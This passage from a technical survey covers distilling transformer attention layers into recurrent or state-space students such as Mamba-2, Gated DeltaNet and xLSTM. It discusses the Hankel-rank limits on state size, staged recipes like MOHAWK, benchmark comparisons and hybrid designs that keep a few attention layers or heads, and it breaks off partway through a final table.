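The first factor depends on the past token and the second on the future one, so $H_k$ is a product of two matrices with inner dimension $n$ and has rank at most $n$. In this case $n$ is the key length $d_k$, often 128. The memory $S_t$ also has $d_v$ rows, but each row stores one coordinate of the value vectors and uses the same mixing matrix, so extra rows don't raise the rank limit.

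The converse is a realisation theorem, a classical result about dynamical systems that Chattopadhyay and colleagues adapted to attention in *Priming*. For any given text, some recurrence with state size $n_{\min}$ reproduces an attention head's mixing matrix exactly, and no recurrence with a smaller state does. The proof constructs the memory as follows. After token k, the tokens so far will contribute one number to each of the T − k remaining outputs. The possible lists of these numbers form a space whose dimension is the rank of $H_k$, so the memory only has to store coordinates in that space. At each new token, the layer drops the first number from the list and adds the new token's future contributions to the rest.

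This construction reads the memory before writing the current token. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state the theorem for a layer that writes first, and such a layer can need one extra dimension. The theorem also allows any matrix $A_t$, whereas Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet allow only matrices of a special form, so they may need a larger state or may reproduce the attention layer only approximately.

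### Three attention patterns

Four tokens are enough to show how the rank behaves. The first matrix below averages all tokens so far. The second attends to the previous token (the first token attends to itself). The third copies the first half of the text into the second half.

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

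Cutting each text in the middle gives these blocks:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\ 0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ 0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the averaging block, the second row is three quarters of the first, so the rank is 1. The rank is also 1 at every other cut and for any length of text. The memory needs to hold only the sum of the values so far, which the layer divides by i at token i.

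Attending to the previous token also has Hankel rank 1, because only one past token matters to anything after the cut. A layer that writes before it reads needs two slots for this. It moves the previous token's value from the first slot to the second, writes the new value into the first, and reads the second. The short convolution in a Mamba block can do the same without the recurrent memory.

Copying is different. At the middle cut, the block is an identity matrix with T/2 rows, so the Hankel rank is T/2. For a text of 8,192 tokens the head would need a state size of 4,096, which is 32 times the usual 128. An approximation doesn't help much either. All the singular values of an identity matrix equal 1, and a matrix of rank n can match only n of them, so the smallest possible squared error is

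$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(\hat H)\le n}\lVert I_{T/2} - \hat H\rVert_F^2 = \frac{T}{2} - n.$$

With n = 128, that leaves 97% of the block's squared weight unmatched.

A student trained on hidden states can match the teacher's output with different weights, but this does little to reduce the memory needed for copying. The memory holds $d_v \times n$ numbers and must return T/2 value vectors of length $d_v$, so n must generally be at least T/2. A smaller n could be enough if the values were partly predictable from one another.

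Real attention weights are never exactly 0, so the exact rank of a real mixing matrix is usually higher than in these examples. In practice, the memory size needed for a good approximation depends on how many singular values of each block are large.

### One text at a time

The theorem applies to one text at a time and can greatly underestimate how much memory is needed. Suppose a text lists 100 names with phone numbers and ends with a question about one of them. If all the other tokens attend only to themselves, the question's row is the only row of the attention matrix with weight on earlier tokens, so the Hankel rank is 1. The recurrence that achieves this stores only the phone number needed for the answer, which it would have to pick out before the question appears.

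A trained layer's state is set before the question arrives, so it has to work for all 100 possible rows. Stacked, these rows form a 100 × 100 identity block, so the layer needs a state size of 100. The proof in *Priming* avoids this requirement because it defines $A_t$ and $B_t$ using rows of M that come after token t, and those rows depend on later queries. The Hankel rank of one text is therefore a lower bound on the state size that a trained layer needs.

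Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers one input at a time and that the rank can be as large as the length of the text. They therefore train a single set of weights over many texts and keep attention in the layers where they expect a high rank.

The examples suggest which of the teacher's features a recurrent student can inherit. Features that depend on a summary of the text, such as its language or general topic, or on only the last few tokens need little memory however long the text is. Features that the feed-forward parts compute from a single hidden state need no memory of earlier tokens, provided that hidden state is right. But a feature such as "the word that followed this name last time" depends on one earlier item, and only a later token shows which item that is. A recurrent student can have that feature while all the candidates fit in its memory, but will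 lose it as their number grows. On short training texts, the student could match the teacher's hidden states closely and show no sign of this limit.

### Fitting real attention matrices

Bick and colleagues, who developed MOHAWK, measured how closely several kinds of mixing matrix can approximate the attention of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 1,000 512-token passages from each of four datasets and one randomly chosen head per layer, and fitted each attention matrix separately. Toeplitz matrices, the simplest family, have the same value along each diagonal, as in a convolution. Causal low-rank matrices correspond to linear attention. The last family contains the matrices of every SSM with the given state size. The table gives the average Frobenius distance on WikiText-103, and results on the other datasets were similar.

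| Family | State size 16 | State size 32 | State size 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz (no state size) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Causal low-rank | 0.619 | 0.322 | 0.132 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.477 | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| General SSM | 0.266 | 0.127 | 0.046 |

The best Toeplitz fit can't have an error larger than the norm of the attention matrix. If all the distances use the same scale, the average matrix therefore had a norm of at least 12, and an error of 0.1 is under 1% of that. Toeplitz matrices do badly partly because they can't single out a token by its position in the text. For example, a head that always attends to the first token has Hankel rank 1, but its weights lie in one column instead of along a diagonal.

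Little of Mamba-2's lead over linear attention comes from varying its decay rate from token to token. At state size 16, adding a fixed decay rate to the low-rank family reduced the distance from 0.619 to 0.530. Letting the rate vary reduced it only slightly more, to 0.522, and adding a separate term for each token's own value reduced it to 0.477.

These small distances don't show that one trained layer could do as well. Each fit used a whole attention matrix, including the rows for later queries, so the test has the same limitation as the theorem. The passages were also only 512 tokens long, so a state size of 64 was an eighth of their length. The same proportion of a 128K-token text would be about 16,000. The results are also averages over layers, so they could hide large errors in a few heads.

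The results of an ablation with trained students were less encouraging. Bick and colleagues converted Phi-1.5 with three of the matrix families, using the same training recipe for each.

| Family | Distance between block outputs | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz | 9.6 | 35.0% |
| Causal low-rank | 7.6 | 36.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 5.5 | 59.2% |

Phi-1.5 itself averages 67.2% on these tasks, and random guessing would score about 35%. The Toeplitz student therefore showed no measurable learning on these tasks, and the low-rank student showed hardly any. Bick and colleagues report a consistent correlation between matrix distance and accuracy. The families rank in the same order on both measures, but the sizes of the gaps differ. The low-rank family was close to Mamba-2 and far ahead of Toeplitz in the matrix test, but the low-rank student's accuracy was close to the Toeplitz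 student's and far below the Mamba-2 student's.

The training recipe probably caused part of that failure. Another group trained a linear-attention student with a different teacher and recipe, and it averaged about 52% on the same five benchmarks.

### Seven mixers under one recipe

That result comes from *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2025), which compares students with seven different mixers, all trained in the same way. The teachers were three SmolLM2 transformers. Over a total of 3 billion tokens, each student learned to match the outputs of its teacher's attention layers, then the teacher's hidden states, and finally the teacher's output probabilities. The table gives each student's average score on seven tasks as a share of its teacher's.

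| Mixer | How it forgets | 140M | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Fades everything and erases selectively | 88.5% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| xLSTM | Fades at a rate set by each token | 92.6% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| DeltaNet | Erases selectively | 85.1% | 78.0% | 88.6% |
| RetNet | Fades at a fixed rate | 86.1% | 82.2% | 87.1% |
| GLA | Fades each channel at its own rate | 87.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
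| Kimi | Fades each channel and erases selectively | 90.2% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Linear attention | Never | 73.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% |

These percentages overstate how much the weaker students recovered, because guessing alone would give an average score of at least 25. With 25 points subtracted from every score, Gated DeltaNet recovered about 90% of the largest teacher's score and linear attention about 52%.

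The ranking that Haller and colleagues describe as stable across sizes was stable mainly at the extremes. Linear attention always came last, and xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet were always in the top three, but Kimi fell from second place to sixth and DeltaNet rose from sixth to third. Kimi's rule includes Gated DeltaNet's as a special case, so in principle it can produce every mixing matrix that Gated DeltaNet can. Its poor result at 1.7B shows that the range of matrices a mixer can produce doesn't by itself determine how well it learns from a teacher.

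More training didn't remove the differences. Haller and colleagues trained the 1.7B students on 10 billion tokens. The leading models levelled off after 6 or 7 billion, and RetNet and DeltaNet levelled off earlier and at lower performance. Haller and colleagues conclude that the mixer limits performance more than the amount of training does, although conversions such as *Priming* have used over ten times as much data.

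The students did much worse when they had to retrieve something exactly. The next table shows how often four of them found a passkey hidden in texts of different lengths.

| Mixer | 512 tokens | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.4% | 97.8% | 81.8% | 29.8% |
| xLSTM | 95.8% | 78.0% | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| DeltaNet | 98.8% | 96.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear attention | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

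Haller and colleagues attribute the decline to memories that fill up. But they cut the training text into chunks of 512 tokens, so the longer tests also measure how well a student handles lengths it wasn't trained on. DeltaNet's fall from 96.2% to zero looks more like a failure to handle unfamiliar lengths than a memory gradually filling. A harder test, in which the hidden item was a long random identifier, avoids this problem at 512 tokens. Gated DeltaNet retrieved the identifier 16.4% of the time, and no other student exceeded 6.2%.

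The same imbalance remained after further training on instructions. The Gated DeltaNet student then reached 87% of its teacher's average score on general tasks but only 58% on retrieval tasks. A student can therefore do well on standard benchmarks and still be much worse than its teacher at retrieval.

### Choosing which layers keep attention

Part of the remedy is to make better use of the student's memory. In many transformers, several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen3-32B, eight query heads share each set. Sharing does attention little harm, because each query can still pick out different tokens from the full cache. But recurrent heads that share keys and values write nearly the same things into their memories, which wastes capacity. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a small trained map that gives each head its own version of the keys and values. This added less than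 1% to the model's parameters, and long-context scores improved for both mixers they tried.

The larger remedy is to keep attention where a fixed-size memory would fail. Computing the Hankel rank of every layer on every input is impractical, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a test that takes less computation. They replace attention in one layer at a time with sliding-window attention over 2,048 tokens and measure how far the transformer's scores drop on five long-context tasks. They then keep attention in the layers where replacing it causes the largest drops. In Qwen3-8B, these layers were mostly in the middle of the network, and in Qwen3-32B they came somewhat later. Replacing attention in the early layers hardly affected either model's scores.

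They justify the test on the grounds that a window of w tokens limits the Hankel rank to w. A layer that passes can therefore function with a rank of at most about 2,048, which is still 16 times the state size of a typical head. A layer that fails may still have a low rank. For example, a layer that averages the whole text has rank 1, but no sliding window can reproduce it. The test measures how far back a layer needs to attend, which is only loosely related to Hankel rank.

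Another experiment in *Priming* confirms that recurrent memory and a sliding window have different strengths. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built hybrids of Qwen3-8B in which half the layers kept full attention and the other half used either a recurrent mixer or a 512-token window. Every recurrent version scored at least 5.5% higher on long-context tasks than the window version, even though the window's cache used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state.

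The selection test works well despite its loose link to rank. The main comparison used hybrids of Qwen3-8B with half their attention layers replaced, with results averaged over three recurrent mixers. At 8K tokens, hybrids with selected layers scored about 6 points higher than those with evenly spaced layers. At 128K tokens, they had 82% of the transformer's long-context score, compared with 52% for even spacing. On verbatim recall, the figures were 89% and 41%.

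Selection also helped on short tasks, where the average was 65.2 with selected layers, 60.6 with even spacing and 68.4 for the transformer. Nearly all of the difference between the two hybrids was in mathematics and reasoning. They scored within a point of each other on knowledge and coding, as one would expect if those abilities depend mostly on components that both hybrids copied from the teacher.

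Earlier work had found that placement mattered much less. When Bick and colleagues kept four of Phi-1.5's 24 attention layers, average accuracy ranged from 62.2% with the last four layers to 64.0% with a roughly even spread. Their benchmarks used short texts, which do little to test long-range retrieval.

### Keeping a few heads

Whole layers are a coarse unit, because retrieval depends on the few heads that carry out the gather-and-aggregate mechanism. Suppose a prompt lists ingredients and their quantities, one per line, followed by a question about the quantity of scallops. A gather head moves information about both the word and the number in "scallops:50" into the newline token at the end of that line. An aggregate head then compares the question with the newline tokens and copies the 50 from the one that matches.

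The two kinds of head need different amounts of memory. A gather head works within one line, so a small state is enough. An aggregate head has the phone-number problem, since any line might be the one that matters. Bick and colleagues found that, in hybrids trained from scratch, the attention layers took on the aggregate role. They also found that these heads do little besides retrieval. The pruned Llama fell to chance on MMLU after losing one of them, but kept its average of 39% on knowledge tasks.

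This suggests a much more efficient hybrid. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, disabled the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on a synthetic lookup task. They kept the heads whose loss reduced accuracy most, replaced the rest with a Mamba-2 variant, and trained the student on the teacher's hidden states and then on its logits. The table gives the student's average as a share of the teacher's.

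| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 100.1% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 101.9% | 95.8% |
| 512 | 103.0% | 98.2% |

Ten attention heads, 2% of the total, closed most of the gap in retrieval and had no clear effect on knowledge. A hybrid of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave nearly the same result, with retrieval rising from 52.1% to 96.4%. One of the five retrieval tasks is the lookup task used to select the heads. Without that task, the Llama student's score rises from about 66% of the teacher's with no attention heads to about 93% with ten.

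Keeping whole layers at regular intervals gave less predictable results. With four of the 16 layers kept, or 128 heads, retrieval ranged from 89.3% to 98.3% depending on which layers they were. The best of these hybrids outperformed the one with ten selected heads, but used far more attention.

Bick and colleagues also found that the recurrent heads could work with less memory once attention handled most of the retrieval. With 20 attention heads kept, reducing the state size from 64 to 8 left knowledge scores unchanged but lowered retrieval from 95.8% to 90.0%. At a state size of 4, retrieval fell to 81.0%.

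In the paper, the hybrid reaches 95% of the teacher's retrieval performance with a state size of 64, but the reported five- to sixfold memory saving over other hybrids assumes a state size of 8. At that smaller size, the ten-head hybrid needs 11.0 MB per text at 4,096 tokens, compared with 35.8 MB for a hybrid that keeps attention in a quarter of its layers and 134.2 MB for the transformer. With a state size of 64, it would need about 14.6 MB. That is still a large saving, but the quarter-attention hybrid would use about 2.5 times as much memory rather than 3.3 times.

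Some retrieval stayed in the recurrent heads. In a student with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, Bick and colleagues again disabled one head at a time. Lookup accuracy fell below 70% when they disabled any one of 11 attention heads or five recurrent heads.

It is unclear whether so few heads would be enough for larger models or longer texts. Bick and colleagues tested only models below 3 billion parameters, and they note that their lookup task may miss heads needed for multi-step retrieval. The *Priming* hybrids kept half of their attention layers, chosen for long-context work, and still scored 18% lower than the transformer at 128K tokens.

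## Aligning a recurrent student to a transformer in stages

A recurrent student's fixed-size memory limits how closely it can match its teacher, and the training procedure determines how close it gets to that limit. Most current procedures resemble MOHAWK, the staged method Bick and colleagues used to turn Phi-1.5 into a Mamba-2 model.

### The three stages of MOHAWK

The student, Phi-Mamba, had a modified Mamba-2 mixer in place of each of the teacher's attention layers. Bick and colleagues trained it on web text from the C4 dataset, in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

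The procedure starts with matrix matching, which trains each student mixer to produce the teacher's mixing matrix:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \lVert M_l(H_{l-1}) - \hat M_l(H_{l-1};\phi)\rVert_F.$$

$H_{l-1}$ contains the teacher's hidden states after the previous block, $M_l$ is the attention matrix of layer l, and $\phi$ are the parameters of the student's mixer. Each student head imitates one attention head, which required a change to Mamba-2 because its heads normally share their queries and keys. The loss doesn't include the value vectors, so a perfect match at this stage doesn't guarantee the right output.

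Output matching comes next. It compares what the two mixers produce:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \lVert \mathcal{A}_l(H_{l-1}) - \hat{\mathcal{A}}_l(H_{l-1};\phi)\rVert_2.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_l$ is the whole attention layer, including the projections that compute the values and map the result back to width d. Any mixing matrix that gives the right output minimizes this loss, and the student's matrices move away from the teacher's for part of this stage.

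Bick and colleagues call this stage "hidden-state alignment", although it compares mixer outputs and not the hidden states between blocks. In Phi-1.5 the two amount to the same thing. Attention and the feed-forward part $F_l$ read the same input, and the block adds both results to it (leaving out normalisation):

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathcal{A}_l(h_{l-1}) + F_l(h_{l-1}).$$

If a student block receives the teacher's hidden states and has the teacher's feed-forward weights, the error in its mixer's output equals the error in its hidden state. But in models such as Llama, the feed-forward part runs after attention, so it also transforms the error.

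The last stage is logit distillation. Bick and colleagues copied the teacher's token embeddings, normalisation layers, feed-forward parts and output layer into the student, then trained the whole network to match the teacher's output probabilities.

| Stage | Loss compares | Input to each student mixer | Trainable parts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix matching | Mixing matrices | Teacher's hidden states | Mixers | 80M |
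| Output matching | Mixer outputs | Teacher's hidden states | Mixers | 160M |
| Logit distillation | Output probabilities | Student's own hidden states | Everything | 2.76B |

The first two stages use only 8% of the tokens. Bick and colleagues stopped output matching after 160 million tokens because the distance and the resulting perplexity had almost stopped improving. Logit distillation was less stable, with occasional spikes in the loss, so they lowered its learning rate for the final model. They suspect that large updates disrupt mixers that are already close to the teacher's.

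### Why the gate and convolution start as identity maps

A Mamba-2 mixer has a recurrent memory, a short convolution like Mamba's, and a gate that multiplies the output by numbers computed from the current token. With random initial weights, the convolution and the gate would distort the output even if the mixing matrix were perfect.

Bick and colleagues therefore start both as identity maps. The convolution gives the current token a weight of 1 and earlier tokens a weight of 0, and the gate is always 1. For one head, the output is then

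$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}_l(X) = \hat M_l(X)\,X W_v W_o,$$

where $W_v$ computes the values and $W_o$ maps the result back to width d. This is the formula for attention with $\hat M_l$ in place of $M_l$, so what the student learned in matrix matching carries over to output matching. The gate and convolution remain trainable and can depart from the identity later if that lowers the loss.

Bick and colleagues removed two other parts of Mamba-2, the nonlinear function after the convolution and the normalisation step before the output projection, because they can't start as identity maps. Both help when training Mamba-2 from scratch, but the student did well without them.

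Other groups had similar trouble with normalisation. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, found that normalisation worsened the match between student and teacher. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, found that it made training seriously unstable in models of about 14 billion parameters or more. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest that adding components the teacher lacks usually helps little, because a short conversion gives the student too little time to learn to use them.

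### Teacher-fed and free-running training

Matrix matching and output matching are teacher-fed, meaning each student layer receives the teacher's hidden states as input. Bick and colleagues state this for matrix matching and imply it for output matching by noting that all layers can train in parallel. Logit distillation is free-running, meaning each layer receives the output of the student's earlier layers.

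Teacher-fed training gives each layer clean inputs and a target that doesn't depend on mistakes elsewhere in the student. The drawback appears when the layers run together. Let $f_l$ and $\hat f_l$ be the l-th blocks of the teacher and the student. The error in the free-running student's hidden states is

$$\hat H_l - H_l = \underbrace{\hat f_l(\hat H_{l-1}) - \hat f_l(H_{l-1})}_{\text{inherited from earlier blocks}} + \underbrace{\hat f_l(H_{l-1}) - f_l(H_{l-1})}_{\text{made by this block}}.$$

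Teacher-fed training reduces only the second term. It does not penalize a layer for amplifying errors from earlier layers, and the layer never receives imperfect inputs, so it cannot learn to correct those errors. In free-running training, the loss depends on both terms.

Training each layer separately also allows an aligned layer to replace the corresponding attention layer while the rest of the teacher stays intact. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) swapped in one such layer at a time and measured how the teacher's recall and common-sense reasoning changed. They then kept attention in the quarter of layers where the swap hurt recall most relative to reasoning. Unlike the sliding-window test in *Priming*, this method tests the actual replacement layer. The whole conversion used 2.3 billion tokens.

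The training text creates a similar mismatch, because standard logit distillation uses existing text, while a student in use continues text that it has generated. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) addresses this by distilling on the student's own output. Its students were hybrid versions of Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, with Gated DeltaNet in place of 75% of the attention layers. The method needs a student that already writes reasonably well, because a weak student's output can collapse into repetition or irrelevant prose, which is poor training material.

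Goldstein and colleagues had a related problem with a converted reasoning model that got stuck in loops. They solved it by making reasoning examples 10% of the training data, without using text generated by the student.

### What each stage adds

To measure how much each stage helps, Bick and colleagues trained students with different combinations of stages on a fixed total of 5 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks. The teacher averaged 64.9%, and random guessing would average about 29%.

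| Stages used | Phi-Mamba | Hybrid with 4 attention layers | Phi-1.5 with new attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching only | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| Logit distillation only | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Output matching and logit distillation | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| All three | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

Phi-Mamba scored about 8 points higher when trained with both output matching and logit distillation than with only one of them. All these students trained on the same total number of tokens, so using some for output matching worked better than using them all for logit distillation. In a separate test, Bick and colleagues started logit distillation from students with different amounts of output matching. Almost all of them eventually reached lower perplexity than a student with no output matching, and those that began closer to the teacher generally did better.

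Phi-Mamba's scores after output matching alone were uneven. It got 75.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the teacher got 75.6%. On LAMBADA, which requires using the wider context of a passage to predict its last word, it scored 18.9% against the teacher's 53.4%. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun or blank refers to, it scored 55.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The knowledge in the copied feed-forward parts was evidently usable before any free-running training, but the student was poor at combining information across tokens.

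Matrix matching adds much less. Phi-Mamba's average rose by 0.4 points, with gains on WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge and losses on ARC-Easy and LAMBADA. The other two students gained 0.8 and 0.6 points. Bick and colleagues also found that a small amount of matrix matching helped students reach a smaller output distance later.

Goldstein and colleagues tried a similar first step with a different recurrent mixer and found that it improved neither training time nor final loss, and that running it longer made the final loss worse. Matrix matching also requires computing the full T × T matrix for every head, which has over 4 million entries for a text of 2,048 tokens, and most later recipes leave this step out.

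### Phi-1.5 as its own student

The last column of the table is a control. Bick and colleagues made a student with the teacher's architecture, copied every weight except those in the attention layers, and trained new attention layers from random weights. This student can in principle reproduce the teacher perfectly, so any shortfall comes from training. The further gap between it and Phi-Mamba comes from changing the mixer.

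With logit distillation alone, Phi-Mamba scored 10.4 points below the teacher. The control scored 5.0 points below, so the new mixer accounts for the other 5.4. With all three stages, the control matched the teacher's average and Phi-Mamba was 2.2 points behind, so the gap between the two mixers shrank by more than half.

The 5-point shortfall under logit distillation alone helps explain why alignment works. A perfect solution existed, but gradient descent did not find it within 5 billion tokens of training on the teacher's logits. Output matching helped the control reach a better solution, as Romero and colleagues thought their hints did for image classifiers.

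After output matching alone, the control also scored 51.3% on LAMBADA, close to the teacher and far above Phi-Mamba's 18.9%. Training layers separately on teacher inputs is therefore not harmful when each layer can match its target closely. Phi-Mamba's layers leave larger errors, which disrupt the assembled network.

The remaining 2.2-point gap may reflect slower learning than attention as well as limits on what Mamba-2 can represent. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since a student can nearly match its teacher's average on some benchmarks and do no better than chance on another. Goldstein and colleagues report that the published Phi-Mamba scored 24.2% on MMLU, where its teacher scored 41.8% and guessing gives 25%.

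### Training only the mixers

In another test, Bick and colleagues froze the token embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer throughout and trained only the Mamba-2 mixers. Phi-Mamba averaged 61.4, compared with 62.7 when all weights were trained. Most of the difference came from WinoGrande, where accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.1%. The hybrid averaged 63.9 when only the mixers were trained and 64.0 when all weights were.

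This is evidence that the new mixers write into the teacher's own hidden-state space. The hidden state after block l is the sum of everything added so far:

$$\hat h_l = x + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(\hat a_k + F_k(\hat h_{k-1})\big),$$

where $x$ is the token's embedding and $\hat a_k$ is the output of the k-th mixer. The embedding, every $F_k$ and the final output layer are the teacher's, and they can't adapt to new coordinates. A student that still scores 61.4 must therefore be giving the frozen parts much the same inputs as the teacher did, at least in the directions that affect these tasks.

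The evidence doesn't cover directions the frozen parts ignore. All the mixers were trained together, so one mixer could use those directions to pass information to a later one in a form the teacher never used.

Goldstein and colleagues, by contrast, report that freezing significantly reduced performance, though they give no figures. They suspect that the feed-forward parts have to adjust because a recurrent mixer uses some dimensions of the hidden state differently. If so, their students moved away from the teacher's hidden-state space to some extent. Those students had RWKV mixers, larger teachers and a fraction of the training tokens, any of which might explain why the results differ.

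Hauzenberger and colleagues found that training the whole student gave better next-token predictions than training only the mixers, but both students' output probabilities were about equally close to the teacher's. Better next-token prediction after unfreezing the other weights therefore doesn't show that the mixers alone were unable to follow the teacher.

### Later recipes

Most later recipes train each mixer to match the attention layer's output and then train the whole network. They differ in the mixer, the number of tokens and the final loss. The table compares them by MMLU, because students differ much more on it than on easier benchmarks and, as the work on gather and aggregate heads showed, it can depend heavily on retrieval. Goldstein and colleagues correct for guessing by reporting

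$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{teacher's accuracy} - \text{chance}},$$

and the last column uses this formula.

| Recipe and teacher | Student's mixer | What is aligned first | Tokens for alignment | Tokens afterwards | Share of MMLU kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK, Phi-1.5 | Mamba-2 | Mixing matrices, then mixer outputs | 240M | 2.76B | −5% |
| *LoLCATs* (2024), Llama-3-8B | Linear attention | Mixer outputs | 40M in total | | −3% |
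| Llamba, Llama-3.1-8B | Mamba-2 | Mixing matrices, then mixer outputs | 5.5B | 6.5B | 84% |
| RADLADS, Qwen2.5-7B | RWKV-7 variant | Mixer outputs | 100M | 600M | 92% |
| xLSTM, Llama-3.1-8B | xLSTM with a sliding window | Mixer outputs | 655M | 5B | 100% |

The teachers, training data and test settings differ, so small gaps in the last column mean little.

*LoLCATs* uses the least computation. After matching mixer outputs by squared error, it applies LoRA, which freezes the copied weights and trains only small low-rank corrections to them. Matching the outputs was often not enough alone, but students with a smaller output error had lower perplexity in the end. The version with pure linear attention fell to chance on MMLU, while a version that adds sliding-window attention kept 73% of the score of its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B.

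In *Llamba*, Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) applied MOHAWK to three Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used far more tokens than MOHAWK had, especially for output matching, which took 5 billion tokens for the largest model. They also left the feed-forward parts trainable. The largest student averaged 67.8 on eight tasks, against 69.4 for its teacher. (The paper gives 68.8 for the student, which doesn't agree with the eight scores it lists.) The 3B student averaged 63.9, above its teacher's 61.9, but all three students were trained with a 70B teacher for their last tokens, so the higher score doesn't show a closer match to the original teacher.

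In the Llamba runs, MMLU scores improved much more slowly than scores on the other tasks, and they depended on the training text. Replacing C4 with educational web pages raised them noticeably but had little effect on most other scores. MOHAWK's original student learned from 3 billion tokens of C4, which may partly explain its failure on MMLU.

RADLADS converts a transformer into a recurrent student using only 350 to 700 million tokens. Goldstein and colleagues copy the teacher's query, key, value and output weights into the student's new mixers, then train the mixers to match the outputs of the teacher's for 100 million tokens, on texts of 512 tokens. After logit distillation, the student does well on most benchmarks but makes poor use of context, so they finish with ordinary next-token training on longer texts. Converting the 7B model took about 7 hours on eight GPUs, and converting a 72B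 model cost less than $2,000.

Skipping output matching left the RADLADS student at a higher loss, even with longer training. Starting the new mixers from random weights instead of copied ones gave worse but still "surprisingly reasonable" results. The choice of mixer mattered at least as much. With plain linear attention, the student kept 64% of the teacher's MMLU score instead of 92%. The RWKV-7 variant matched the teacher's attention outputs faster and more closely than the RWKV-6 variant, and then reached a lower distillation loss.

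### xLSTM with a sliding window

Hauzenberger and colleagues report the best match to a teacher's benchmark scores. Each of their mixers combines a recurrent memory with sliding-window attention over the last 512 tokens and the first four:

$$\hat a_t = o_t\,\text{recurrent}_t + (1-o_t)\,\text{window}_t.$$

The layer computes $o_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. The first four tokens matter because many heads in the teacher put most of their attention weight on the first token, whatever the text. A purely recurrent version reproduced this pattern poorly, and did worse as the text got longer. Hauzenberger and colleagues suspect the cause is that the memory fades.

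The first stage trains only the new parts of the mixer to match the outputs of the teacher's attention layers. Hauzenberger and colleagues call this stage "necessary but not sufficient" because its benefits level off quickly. All of the student's parameters are then trained on a loss that weights predicting the actual next token at 0.9 and matching the teacher's probabilities at 0.1. Using only the teacher-matching term worked worse. Removing that term slightly lowered the prediction loss but let the student drift far from the teacher.

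The student of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 74.4 on six knowledge and language tasks, compared with 74.0 for its teacher. For the instruction-tuned version, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained four specialists on 5 billion tokens each and averaged their weights. The merged model scored 55% on mathematics problems, compared with 50% for its teacher, but only 20% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where its teacher scored 32%. The gain in mathematics probably comes partly from the specialised training data, so it can't be attributed to the conversion.

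The instruction-tuned students did far worse at retrieval, which required finding an item hidden in a long text. Their teachers did this almost perfectly. The student of Qwen2.5-7B found a single item 14.0% of the time in texts of 4,096 tokens and 2.4% of the time in texts of 16,384 tokens. A 512-token window covers 12.5% and 3.1% of those texts, respectively. If the items were spread evenly, the student found them about as often as they fell inside the window, which suggests that its recurrent memory contributed almost nothing to this task.

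The first of those lengths was also the training length, so unfamiliar length alone can't explain the failure. Hauzenberger and colleagues note that their training data contained no long-context tasks, and that fine-tuning damaged the transformer's long-context performance too. They leave open how much of the loss better data could recover.

### Going through linear attention first

*Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the mixer in two steps, first turning softmax attention into linear attention and then turning linear attention into Mamba-2. This works because Mamba-2 without decay is linear attention.

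The first step uses a trained feature map, $\varphi(x) = \sigma(Wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. It gives the mixing matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\varphi(q_i)^\top \varphi(k_j)}{\sum_{l\le i}\varphi(q_i)^\top\varphi(k_l)},$$

whose numerator stands in for the exponential in softmax. For 1 billion tokens, only the feature maps learn. The loss is the cosine loss between the hidden states of student and teacher after each block, not between their mixer outputs.

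Mamba-2 then reuses these queries and keys. Its decay, convolution and gate are set to have no effect, so it starts out computing exactly what the linear-attention student computed. Everything except the embeddings and output layer trains on ordinary next-token prediction for another 9 billion tokens.

The teacher was Pythia-1B, with a perplexity of 13.86 on web text. The Mamba-2 student reached 14.01. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects an error that had kept the fading from training properly.) Perplexity depended strongly on how the 10 billion tokens were divided:

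| Share of tokens spent on alignment | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
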